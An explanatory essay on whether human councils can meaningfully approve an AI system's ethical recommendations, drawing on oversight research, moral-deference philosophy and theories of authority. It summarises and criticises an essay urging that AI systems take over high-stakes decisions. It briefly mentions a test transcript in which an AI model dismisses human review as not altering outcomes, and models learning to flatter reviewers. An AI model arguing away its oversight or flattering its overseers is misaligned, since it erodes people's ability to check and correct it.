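# Human councils that approve an AI system's ethical decisions: whether review can be meaningful when the system knows more

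## What a validating council is and when its approval means something

A validating council is a group of people who must approve an AI system's ethical recommendation before it takes effect. An ethical recommendation is a proposed decision together with the facts, forecasts, inferences and value weights that support it. A value weight sets how much one consideration counts against another, such as a life saved today against several years of life later. The arrangement is attractive because a hospital, an aid agency or a government gets a broader analysis than its own staff could produce, and people still make the final decision.

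In outline, the procedure runs like this:

1. An institution puts a question to the AI system.
2. The system collects evidence, forecasts what each option would lead to and ranks the options by a set of value weights.
3. It issues a recommendation with an explanation.
4. The council reads the explanation, asks questions, and then approves the recommendation, refuses it or sends it back for changes.
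5. An approved recommendation takes effect. After a refusal the institution falls back on whatever procedure it had before.

A validating council is a type of proposal with no standard version. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human intellect, describes a moral adviser that the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu proposed in 2018. The adviser would work out what a person's stated values imply, and the two philosophers describe it as better informed than any human moral expert. It serves one person and needs nobody's approval. *AllotNet* (2026) presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid that is closer to a council. The machine ranks cases and builds a queue, while a person sets the value weights, judges, vetoes and can ask why. The model's underlying rule is that the system may not reject anyone on its own.

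All such designs are difficult to justify because developers build many AI systems to make better decisions than human experts do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) records this as a basic objection to having people check these systems. The capability asymmetry is the gap between what a system can analyse and what its reviewers can check. If it is wide, it is unclear what the council's approval adds.

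### The ethical resonance proposal

*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (Zgliczyński-Cuber, 2025) gives the clearest description of a system that knows more than its reviewers. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. It hypothesizes that suitably designed AI systems, which it calls ethical resonators, could find "moral meta-patterns" that people cannot see because of their biology, culture and limited cognition. A meta-pattern is a high-level normative structure that appears across different ethical systems, is logically consistent, yields judgements in new cases and stays stable as circumstances change. In the proposed design, one module, perhaps a language model, generates candidate patterns. A second module tests them by logic or explicit rules and returns the results for another round. An interface then shows people the conclusions and the weight given to each consideration.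 Suggested uses include resource allocation in public health emergencies.

The paper leaves the "interpretation, validation, and application" of the findings to people, and in one of its implementation routes human experts criticise candidate patterns. One of its open problems is who should accept or reject a resonator's findings, and on what basis. A validating council would be one answer, but the paper does not propose one. It mentions ethics councils with legal authority once, in a list of governance models from other researchers.

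Zgliczyński-Cuber concedes that the usual criteria for verifying such a finding (coherence, correspondence with reality, expert consensus) may be insufficient when the finding goes beyond current ethical understanding. He suggests three approaches: comparing systems with different architectures and training data, testing whether a pattern predicts how ethical systems change over time, and seeing whether independent systems converge. None of these would help a council much. Convergence is evidence only to the extent that the systems' errors are independent, and he notes that their training data are products of human culture, so several systems could share one inherited mistake. Predicting how moral opinion will change does not show that the later opinion is better, and the prediction could take decades to test, which is too long for a hospital to wait.

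He also proposes that ethicists rate the system's reasoning without knowing its source. Whether this is a real test depends on what "invisible" means. If a pattern is hard to find but easy to recognise once someone points it out, expert ratings do test it, and a council can do useful work. If the pattern stays opaque even after explanation, the ratings measure how persuasive the text is.

### A plan for rationing intensive-care beds

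In a hypothetical epidemic, a hospital has 40 staffed intensive-care beds and expects 65 patients to need one. An AI system produces a plan that ranks the patients for beds. It infers the ranking from 200 premises: 120 facts, 70 forecasts and 10 value weights.

Facts include the number of staffed beds and each patient's kidney function. A lay council member can compare a bed count with the ward's register, but an intensive-care doctor might also notice that the register includes beds with no nurse.

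Nobody can check a single forecast on the day it is made, and the outcome doesn't settle whether it was right, because a patient given a 40% chance of survival may live or die. The council can check the system's record, though, by asking whether about four in ten of the earlier patients given a 40% chance survived. A lay member can ask that question and understand the answer, but judging whether those patients resemble the present ones takes an expert.

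A lay member can follow a short inference, for instance that patient A comes before patient B because A gains more from a bed. A statistician can rerun the whole calculation, but neither of them can hold in mind how 200 premises together produce one ranking.

The value weights are the part lay members are best qualified to judge. Doctors have no special authority on whether a 30-year-old should go before a 70-year-old with the same chance of survival, because that is not a medical question. An ethicist can help by showing what a given weight would imply in other cases.

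Not all the value choices are among the ten premises labelled as such. If the system forecasts survival to discharge, the two patients rank equal; if it forecasts years of life gained, the younger one goes first. Someone made that choice when building the forecasting model, but it looks like a technical detail in the council's papers. Rivelli (2025) argues more generally that a machine can learn from data only with prior assumptions about which patterns to favour, and that for a machine that learns ethics, those assumptions are value-laden choices that accountable people should make. *AllotNet* partly addresses this by having people set readable weights themselves, but the weights cover only the values that somebody thought to express that way.

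A recommendation is sound when it is free of factual error, invalid inference, serious omission and value weights that the council would reject if it understood them. A wrong forecast does not by itself make the plan unsound, since an outcome with a 70% chance fails to occur three times in ten. If the plan leaves out patients at a small rural hospital that has no intensive-care unit, it is unsound even if all 200 premises are correct. Checking the premises will not reveal that omission, but a council member who knows the district might notice it.

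### Four gaps between system and reviewer

Capability asymmetry covers several different shortfalls, with different remedies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for human oversight that helps distinguish them. Overseers must have the right information, notice the relevant cues in it and interpret them correctly. They must then have a way to intervene that is feasible at the time.

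The information gap occurs when the council lacks relevant evidence. For example, the survival model may have been trained on data from hospitals with much younger patients, and nobody put this in the file. Better disclosure can close this gap, as long as someone other than the system decides what to disclose.

A council has a skill gap when its members have the evidence but cannot interpret it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), points out that people who feel unqualified tend to defer to a system's apparent expertise. This contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and overlook evidence against it. Training members and including experts on the council help up to a point.

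Checking 200 premises at ten minutes each takes 33 hours and 20 minutes, more than four full working days, while patients wait. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which discusses control over advanced AI, meaningful human control requires, among other things, the capacity to act while intervention can still change the outcome. The members could check a random sample, or they could divide the premises among themselves, but then nobody would see the whole plan.

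Much technical research addresses the gaps in skill and time. This work, called scalable oversight, develops methods for weaker supervisors to judge the work of stronger AI systems. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In another, consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question the system.

The remaining gap is the lack of an agreed standard of correctness. The council can check the number of beds against a register, but no similar record settles whether ten more years for one patient outweigh two more years for each of four others, and extra documents, training or hours will not change that. Members who cannot grasp the system's reasons may resort to moral deference, which is accepting a moral conclusion because a trusted source holds it. The definition of a sound recommendation avoids the need for an agreed standard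 by judging value weights by what this council would accept if it understood them. The drawback is that two councils with different values could both be right to reach opposite verdicts on the same plan, and a council with bad values can correctly find a bad plan sound.

Understanding a decision does not give a reviewer the authority to stop it. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that a reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and some means of altering the result. Without these, they write, approval becomes "largely formal". A validating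 council has the authority by definition, but it can lose the means of altering the result. If a hospital has no other way of allocating beds, the council's members know that a refusal would leave it without a plan.

### Comparing approval rates

The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when people's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, rather than being a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. This states the aim well but is hard to measure. A more measurable definition is that review is meaningful when the council approves sound recommendations at a higher rate than unsound ones and its review can change the outcome. Approval is formal when the council would have given it whether or not the recommendation was sound. The council's detection rate is the share of unsound recommendations it refuses.

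Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are sound, *a* the share of sound ones that the council approves, and *b* the share of unsound ones that it approves. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an approved recommendation is sound:

P(sound | approved) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Take a system whose recommendations are sound 95% of the time and two councils that both approve 98% of the sound ones. A lax council also approves 90% of the unsound ones, while a careful council approves 30% of them. Out of 1,000 recommendations:

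| | Lax council | Careful council |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and approved (of 950) | 931 | 931 |
| Unsound and approved (of 50) | 45 | 15 |
| Detection rate | 10% | 70% |
| Overall approval rate | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| Approved recommendations that are sound | 95.4% | 98.4% |

Before any review, a recommendation has a 95% chance of being sound. Approval by the lax council raises that chance by less than half a percentage point, while approval by the careful council raises it to 98.4%. The careful council also stops two thirds of the unsound plans that the lax council lets through.

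The overall approval rates hardly differ, and an outsider usually sees only those. A council with perfect judgement would approve exactly 95%. A council that refused 54 of every 1,000 recommendations at random would match the careful council's 94.6% but add nothing. So an outsider cannot tell from a high or slightly lower approval rate whether a council is rubber-stamping or reviewing diligently. In a test transcript in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), an AI model nevertheless treats 99.1% agreement as showing that human review does not meaningfully alter outcomes.

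The lax council could match the careful council's detection rate by refusing 70% of all plans at random, but it would then also reject 665 of the 950 sound plans. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise, distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well a judge tells flawed work from sound work, and the criterion, which is how much evidence of a flaw the judge wants before refusing. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d′*, converts the refusal rates for unsound and sound plans into standard deviations of a normal distribution and subtracts the second from the first. It is about 0.8 for the lax council, 2.6 for the careful one and zero for the council that draws lots.

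An experiment shows how far the criterion can move on its own. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. They varied the length and apparent rigour of the account accompanying each recommendation, and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the restaurant it described. The models caught at least 99% of the errors throughout. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%, while the two strongest models barely changed. Labelling the evidence cut the wrongful rejections sharply but did not end them. The near-perfect detection does not carry over to a human council, because these judges were machines and always had the evidence that exposed each error in front of them, which a council facing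 200 premises cannot count on. The reason for reporting both missed errors and wrongful rejections still applies, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) likewise criticises studies of human users that report only accuracy or agreement with the AI.

A readiness to approve is not a fault in itself. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards acceptance improves a person's results when the AI advising them is more accurate than they are. A council reviewing a system that is right 95% of the time should approve most of what it sees. But if the council cannot tell good plans from bad ones, the quality of the outcome depends entirely on the system.

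The public can see a council's approval rate but not its detection rate, because nobody knows at the time which recommendations were unsound. The council can rarely work out its detection rate from its own record. A council that decides 20 plans a year from the system above meets, on average, one unsound plan a year, and may never learn which it was. Estimating the detection rate requires seeded cases, which are cases with a known flaw placed among the real ones.

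## Accepting a moral conclusion one cannot check: the philosophical arguments

Seeded cases work only if the person who plants the flaw can say what it is. A wrong bed count is easy to specify. But suppose one of the ten value weights in the intensive-care plan gives a patient no credit for already being in a bed. Staff are then allowed to move that patient out whenever a newcomer would gain more from the bed. No council member would have proposed this, several dislike it, and the system's argument for it is forty pages long. Could the members still be justified in believing that the weight is right?

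### What a layperson can know about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one supposed expert over another without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and past record. His layperson is choosing between two experts who disagree, but a council usually reviews only one system, so a competing judgment has to come from a second system or from doctors who would rank the patients differently.

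An argument justifies belief directly when the listener can see that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks novices can seldom do this, because many of an expert's premises are esoteric, meaning that novices cannot tell whether they are true. A lay member cannot judge, for example, how far failing kidneys lower a patient's chance of survival. But a lay member can weigh the steps of the argument about beds, such as the claim that refusing a bed and taking one away lead to the same death. The main obstacle there is the argument's length, which is forty pages.

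Goldman also describes an indirect way to compare experts. If one rebuts every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, a listener has some evidence of who knows more, even without being able to judge the rebuttals. He warns that quick, smooth replies are poor evidence of expertise, since well-coached witnesses give them too. They are even weaker evidence when they come from a language model, which can reply as fluently to a good objection as to a bad one. Lay council members therefore learn much less from a fluent answer than from the system's failure to answer.

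Agreement counts for something only if the second expert might have disagreed. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let *H* be the claim that the plan is sound, and let *X* and *Y* be the endorsements of two AI systems. The two endorsements together have the evidential strength

P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

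The last bracket is what the second system adds. If the council starts at even odds and the first system endorses 80% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, its endorsement raises the probability that the plan is sound to 80%. If the second system then agrees with the first 90% of the time whether or not the plan is sound, the last bracket equals 1 and the probability stays at 80%. If it agrees 90% of the time when the plan is sound but only 45% of the time when it is unsound, the probability rises to 89%. The same reasoning applies with the council in the place of *Y*. If its members follow the system equally often whether it is right or wrong, they are giving formal approval, and outsiders learn nothing from it.

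Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who picked a leader after studying the leader's record does add evidence, which supports Coady's objection. But this would not apply to two systems that absorbed the same opinions from the same training data, since neither picked the other.

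Goldman treats credentials as an indirect form of agreement, because examiners certify people who share the field's methods and basic beliefs. An examiner can certify a survival model by testing it on old patient records. But the philosopher Cholbi argues that neither of the conditions he identifies for being a moral expert, one concerning knowledge and one concerning testimony, is independent of moral theory. An examiner who cares only about total years of life saved would pass a system that gives patients no credit for already occupying a bed, while one who thinks doctors owe something extra to patients already in their care would fail it.

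Information about interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a finding that, among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A council can likewise ask who built the system and whether the hospital saves money when patients leave intensive care sooner. The system may also have a bias that would not appear in any contract. Lu (2026) notes in *Meta-ethics and AI* that training on people's preferences often makes language models flatter their users. A system trained that way could learn to write recommendations that councils like.

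Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction that an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only astronomers could assess the prediction when he wrote, but anyone will be able to check it on the day. A novice who has seen many such predictions come true can infer that the predictor is an expert without becoming one. A council can check the system's past survival forecasts in the same way, but no later event will let laypeople see that the value weight was right.

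A council can therefore come to trust the system's forecasts based on its record, but it has little besides the arguments to help it judge the contested value weight. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about novices in general and doubts that such methods reliably lead them to better-justified judgements. That seems too pessimistic for survival forecasts, because they have many publicly known outcomes.

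### Why ethics may differ from medicine

A person can believe that Tartu is in Estonia just because a geographer says so, but believing that eating meat is permissible only because a moral expert says so seems odd. Sarah McGrath uses this contrast in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) to raise a puzzle for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are such facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, and relying on those people should be no odder than relying on a geographer.

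According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, McGrath restricts the puzzle to pure moral deference, in which the expert has no advantage in non-moral knowledge or mental functioning. A teacher who is annoyed with a student can properly let a calmer colleague grade the paper. By the same reasoning, a tired doctor who has grown fond of one patient can properly rely on the system's ranking. Most of what the council accepts from the system, including all 120 facts and all 70 forecasts, falls outside the puzzle.

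Deference to a superior AI system may still be pure deference, because the system's advantages may not bear on the question at hand. A system that reads faster and forecasts better may have no advantage in deciding what a doctor owes to a patient already in a hospital bed. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the oddness of moral deference to the oddness of deferring to an equal. If that is correct, deferring to a real superior would be fine, but the council would need evidence that the system is its superior on this question.

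McGrath and many other philosophers think this sort of evidence is hard to get in ethics. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but a layperson apparently can't check a moral adviser without working out the moral answer independently, and anyone who can do that doesn't need the adviser. Some philosophers have proposed checking instead whether people's lives go better after they take the advice. That might work for advice about a marriage. In the epidemic, however, the patient whom staff move out of a bed may be dead by evening, and the dispute is about whether the newcomer's survival makes up for that. Complaints from families and distress among nurses could still help the council notice something the plan overlooked.

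Alison Hills raised a different objection in 2009, which would apply even if moral experts were easy to identify. She argued that deference can give a person a true moral belief without moral understanding. On her account, understanding why an act is wrong means being able to follow an explanation, put it in one's own words and say what would change if the reasons were different. A council member who understands the plan can say whether the weight would still be right if the newcomer stood to gain one extra month, while a member who has deferred has to ask the system. Hills also holds that doing the right thing for the right reasons requires this understanding, though she allows that there are probably situations in which a person should defer.

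Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, shows how to accept her point without drawing the practical conclusion. Deferring may nearly always be what one should do, given the danger of acting wrongly, and still be second best to finding the answer oneself. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* adds that deference is a normal part of moral education, since true beliefs taken on trust help people reach understanding later. A council's strongest reason to want understanding is practical, because members who understand why the plan ranks patients as it does are more likely to notice when it has left somebody out.

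### The risk of refusing to defer

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that refusing to defer can itself be wrong. Other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong. If a source is more reliable than I am on a moral question, insisting on my own judgement adds to that risk, and I have no right to add to it for the sake of my own moral understanding. The argument is stronger for a council than for a private person, because other people bear the consequences of the council's decisions.

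Suppose a council member and the system each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about who should get a bed, and assume for now that each question has a correct answer. The system is right 90% of the time and the member 70%, and their errors are independent.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Member right | 63 | 7 |
| Member wrong | 27 | 3 |

The member and the system disagree in 34 cases. A member who always insists gets 27 of those wrong, and one who always defers gets 7 wrong, so Enoch's duty clearly favours deferring. But a member who always defers approves every plan, including the ten bad ones. If every member does this, each has behaved responsibly, but the council has a detection rate of zero and its approval has become a formality.

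The solution is to treat a disagreement between the member and the system as a reason to re-examine the case, before anyone decides which is right. When they agree, the system is wrong in 3 cases out of 66, about 5%. When they disagree, it is wrong in 7 out of 34, about 21%. Re-examining the disputed third of the cases would therefore cover seven of the system's ten errors, even though the system is usually right in those cases too. This works only if the member reaches a verdict before seeing the system's, and if the member's errors are at least partly independent of the system's.

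Enoch's argument also needs a source that the council has reason to think more reliable, and it doesn't explain how to find one. The table simply assumes the 90% figure. A hospital could use its records to estimate such a figure for the forecasts, but not for the value weight, because there is again no way to check whether the weight is right.

Enoch explains why deference seems fishy even when it is right. *Moral Deference* summarises his argument that the emotions tied to moral judgement respond to particular features of a situation, and only rarely to the bare thought that something is wrong. A nurse is upset because a man is struggling to breathe, but being told that moving him would be "wrong, for reasons not given" would not upset her in the same way. Enoch thinks our unease about deference is part of a wider unease about opaque evidence in ethics, meaning evidence that an act is wrong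 that does not show what makes it wrong. A recommendation that rests on 200 premises is very opaque in this sense.

### What would make the conclusion correct

The argument so far rests on the assumption that there is a correct answer for the system or the council to find. Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral answer correct, and the council's job differs from one account to another.

If moral truths are independent of us, the council can be mistaken about them. Its members may reject the value weight because it is wrong, or because they share a prejudice that people will find shameful in a century. Their rejection is evidence against it, but evidence from a more reliable source could override theirs. On this view, a recommendation can be sound by the council's own values and still be morally wrong.

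Other philosophers hold that a moral claim is correct if people would endorse it after proper reflection. On this view, a council's considered verdict is part of what makes the answer right. If the members have understood the rule about beds and still reject it, the rule is mistaken for them, however intelligent the system is. The difficulty is deciding when a verdict counts as considered. Members who recoil from the rule in the first five minutes have not yet reflected. They would need to know how many more patients survive under it, hear the best case on each side, and see what their verdict commits them to elsewhere, such as whether a patient waiting in an ambulance has a weaker claim than one already on the ward. Their answer should also stay the same when the question is reworded. Seven people are also at best a sample of those whose endorsement matters.

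On this second view, deference undermines itself. A member who endorses a value weight only because the system recommends it has not reflected on it, so the endorsement cannot help make the weight correct. The first view avoids this problem because it treats the member as a detector, and a detector that copies a better one gives better readings. Even on the second view, members can still rely on the system for facts and for working out what their own values imply.

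The labels "realist" and "anti-realist" only roughly mark the division. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* points out that Christine Korsgaard, who rejects realism, thinks that being an agent commits everyone to the same basic moral law. On her view, the right answer does not depend on who is asking, so the council's role is again to detect it.

Lu reports an argument by the philosophers Klincewicz and Frank that engineers who build a moral adviser face a different danger depending on what they think it does. If they treat it as a "moral microscope" for objective facts, and nobody has a reliable way of knowing moral facts, it may present a bias as a discovery. If they treat it as a device for organising human attitudes, its advice can look arbitrary, and it may be unclear why anybody needs it. The second worry seems answerable, because people often don't know what their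 own values imply across 65 patients, and a system that works this out is useful even if it discovers no moral facts.

A council can review a recommendation without settling metaethics, because a rejection that survives reflection counts against the recommendation on either view. The views differ on whether a sufficiently reliable system could ever be entitled to overrule that rejection.

### The case for handing over the decision

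*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a pseudonymous guest post for the research organisation Forethought, holds that it can be reasonable to accept a moral conclusion one cannot check. It goes much further, arguing that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions in place of humans. These systems would revise their values in response to moral argument rather than preserve current human values.

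Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could be more virtuous than people if developers made them so, better at hard factual questions, and fast enough in their decisions to keep up with very rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people are likely to be making grave moral errors now, since nearly every earlier society did, and that a small error in values could lose most of what a technologically advanced future might contain. Advice alone would not fix this, because people tend to correct the errors they least mind correcting, so they would reject the recommendations that matter most. The essay's example is the suffering of wild animals, which most people would probably go on ignoring even if a superintelligent system told them it was important.

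The essay sets six conditions for the handover:

- There is strong evidence that the systems are not scheming.
- They are good at philosophy, care about moral truth and sometimes hold moral views that people don't.
- They are willing to change their values and do not lock in their current ones.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they receive.
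- They have already made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company.

Under the proposal, the systems should follow the moral facts if there are any. Otherwise, they should act as a parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection, so that a theory half of humanity would end up accepting gets half the seats. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests requiring leading models from rival companies to agree before a plan goes ahead, keeping a legal way for humans to take power back, and perhaps leaving the solar system under human control while AI systems decide about the rest of space.

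The essay argues against a human veto by comparing it to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, for many years the world's top-ranked chess player, which would make his play worse. The table above partly supports this. A member who vetoes the system at every disagreement stops 7 bad decisions and 27 good ones, which is worthwhile only if carrying out a bad decision does nearly four times as much harm as blocking a good one. That is seldom true in chess but can be true in ethics, because a hospital can approve a delayed plan next week, whereas it cannot revive a patient who died under a bad one. A council can also send a decision back with a question, which the beginner in the example cannot do.

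The comparison has a more basic weakness. We know that Carlsen is better than the beginner because he wins. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics is less verifiable than many other domains, but leaves most of the answer to a later essay. The tests mentioned in this essay are a survey of professional philosophers and philosophy benchmarks. Philosophers can judge whether an argument is careful and original, but they disagree about which conclusions are true, so their ratings cannot show that a system's conclusions are true. Bentham's Bulldog also asks how we would know that a value is objectively good and doesn't merely appeal to the AI. The proposed answer is to ask the AI once we have some assurance of its philosophical skill, so it depends entirely on that assurance.

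Agreement among rival companies' models is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. It would guard against a company that built its own interests into its model, but not against mistakes that all the models share. The essay bases its claim that current AI systems are already nicer and more reflective than people on the quality of their answers to questions, which is weak evidence of how they would use power. Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that a handover would disenfranchise people by saying that good decisions may matter more than who makes them. Whether they do is a question about political authority as much as about knowledge.

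The essay supports councils in one respect, because it argues for a period before any handover in which people make high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI. It compares this period to the years when a human with a chess program could beat a stronger program playing alone. A validating council suits such a period. If the council recorded its disagreements with the system and who later changed their mind, it would also produce some of the evidence that the six conditions require. Experiments on how AI advice changes moral judgements will matter in interpreting that record, because a member may change their mind through reflection or mere persuasion.

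### Verdicts that nobody can understand

People can at least understand the rule about beds. Lu considers future systems whose moral views would be "alien or even incomprehensible" to people, and whose aims might include spreading intelligence or stabilising the galaxy. He compares us to ants faced with human morality.

He thinks two familiar theories offer little help. Relativists, who hold that moral truth varies with culture or standpoint, can say the system has a moral culture of its own. But they usually ask us to tolerate other cultures because we would think the same had we grown up there, and nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligent machine. Relativists also have no way to settle the conflict when both sides must share a decision. Universalists hold that some moral truths apply to everyone. On their view, if the system is far better than we are at moral reasoning, it is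 more likely than we are to have found those truths, and we seem bound to follow it even where that harms us.

The universalist's conclusion depends on the system really being better, and an incomprehensible verdict is no evidence of that. Lu suggests that an ethics alien to humans would be a significant sign of superintelligence. But a fault in training could also produce an alien ethics, and a council that can't follow the system's reasons can't tell from the verdict alone whether it reflects superintelligence or a fault. The council could reject every verdict it doesn't understand, but it would then lose any moral discovery that nobody can explain.

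How serious that loss is depends on whether such discoveries exist. The past errors that Bentham's Bulldog cites, among them torture and the oppression of people for their race or sex, do not suggest that they are common. Humans could always have understood the case against those practices, and the victims could have explained it to anyone willing to listen. History supports giving a council better arguments and more time to hear them. But we can list only the errors that people eventually recognised, so we cannot tell from the record how many others there are.

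## Whether the council's approval gives the decision authority

A recommendation can be right without anyone being entitled to impose it. Suppose the system is right that the hospital should move a patient out of a bed when a newcomer would gain more from it. The patient's daughter may accept the whole argument and still ask who gave anyone the right to move her father.

Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority from practical authority (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Authority*, 2004). A theoretical authority gives people a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does. A practical authority gives people a reason to act, and most theorists hold that this reason doesn't depend on the order's content. For example, a driver should keep to a 55 mph limit because the legislature set it, even if 60 would be just as safe. If the bed plan has practical authority, a nurse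 who thinks it mistaken still has a duty to carry it out. The system's knowledge makes it a plausible theoretical authority, but philosophers disagree about how much theoretical authority contributes to practical authority.

### Why knowing best is not enough

The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others, but he denies that this gives those people the right to give orders. If one religion is true, its followers know best about a great deal, but this doesn't entitle them to coerce everyone else. Estlund made the same argument about economists in Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. He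 thinks expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, a range that excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are mistaken.

The system's claim to forecast survival well could pass this test based on its record. But its claim to know how much it matters that a patient already has a bed could not pass, because a doctor can think hospitals owe more to patients already in their care without being crazy or vicious.

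In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best", if true, is a far better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test was close to a circular defence of democracy. This suspicion has some force, since whoever decides which views are reasonable also largely decides who may rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* adds that the argument does not block every form of rule by experts. Still, without some condition like Estlund's, it is hard to say what is wrong with rule by the true religion.

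Estlund would base a decision's authority on the procedure that produced it. The procedure must be more than fair, since a coin toss is fair but nobody would accept it as a way of making law. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, so a jailer may not free a convict he privately believes innocent. It binds them partly because trials, with their evidence, cross-examination and deliberation, tend to reach the right answer.

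By this standard, a council can make mistakes and know less than the system, but its procedure must tend to catch unsound plans, and outsiders must be able to see that it does. A council that approves every plan as a formality is like a jury that convicts everyone the prosecutor charges. If the prosecutor is usually right, so is the jury, but it is unclear why the jury's agreement should bind anybody. The share of unsound plans that the council catches is therefore evidence about its authority as well as its usefulness.

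A good procedure also needs someone entitled to set it up. In an example from Lea Brilmayer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a board's silence counts as consent when its chair proposes a meeting, but not when a window washer makes the same proposal. Likewise, if seven volunteers in a café approve the bed plan, their approval gives the nurses no duty to follow it, however carefully they reviewed it. The council's approval carries only the authority that the law or the hospital has given the council. That approval is also not the patient's consent. Estlund notes that a doctor's right to treat someone comes mainly from that person's consent, and the man who loses his bed has not consented.

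### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives expertise a larger role. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that one person normally has authority over another if the second would conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the first's directives as binding than by following those reasons directly. The directives should rest on those reasons, and the subject then deliberates from the directives instead of the reasons behind them. The exception is matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as choosing one's friends.

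This seems to favour the system, because doctors already have reason to save as many patients as they can and may save more by following the plan. But Raz also requires that subjects can know that an authority meets his conditions. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) quotes him as saying that a belief in its authority would otherwise be "haphazard". The disputed value weight cannot meet this requirement, although the forecasts can.

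Placani doubts that people can meet the requirement even with ordinary authorities. If people would do better by treating a body as legitimate, they have a reason to act as if it were, which is different from a reason to believe that it is. They may also be unable to compare the value of acting better with the value of deciding for themselves, and the standard of acting better may be too vague to apply. The last two doubts apply well to the council, because its members disagree about what a better ranking of patients would be.

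Raz's account allows authority over some matters and not others, so a hospital could treat the system as authoritative about survival and leave the value weights for people to decide. But the hospital could not coherently give the system Razian authority over the council's whole decision. If the system's directives replaced the members' own reasons for and against the plan, the members would have nothing left to review. The system therefore has to be the council's adviser, and the directive that nurses follow has to come from the council. Raz also lets people depart from an authority in clear cases without reopening every decision. A council could similarly approve most plans and refuse those with a plain error, such as the one that left out the rural hospital.

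Stephen Darwall's example of a financial adviser shows a limit of Raz's theory. A client might do better by following the adviser's instructions exactly, but the adviser has no standing to demand it. Raz replies that someone can have a duty to follow directives without owing it to the person who issues them. That may rescue his theory, but it doesn't tell the daughter who has the standing to move her father. *The Role of Authority* similarly objects that being able to play an authority's role is not enough to have authority. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, also argues that sound outcomes cannot fully explain the authority of democratic decisions.

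### Reasons people can follow and power they can contest

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that any use of that power must be justifiable by reasons accessible to them. He wrote this principle for constitutions, but if it is extended to a hospital's bed plan, it requires the council to give the daughter reasons she can assess. Telling her that "the system is usually right" is not enough. The council might do this without following all 200 premises, if it can state the few considerations that decided her father's case. These must be the considerations that actually moved him down the ranking, not a plausible explanation written afterwards.

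*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) reaches a similar demand from the question of what makes the public recognise a decision as legitimate. It argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary when a system cannot justify them in a way people can understand, and that people also look for an identifiable author and a real chance of reconsideration. A council can easily provide the author, and a family can ask it to reconsider, but the council can provide a justification only if it has understood one.

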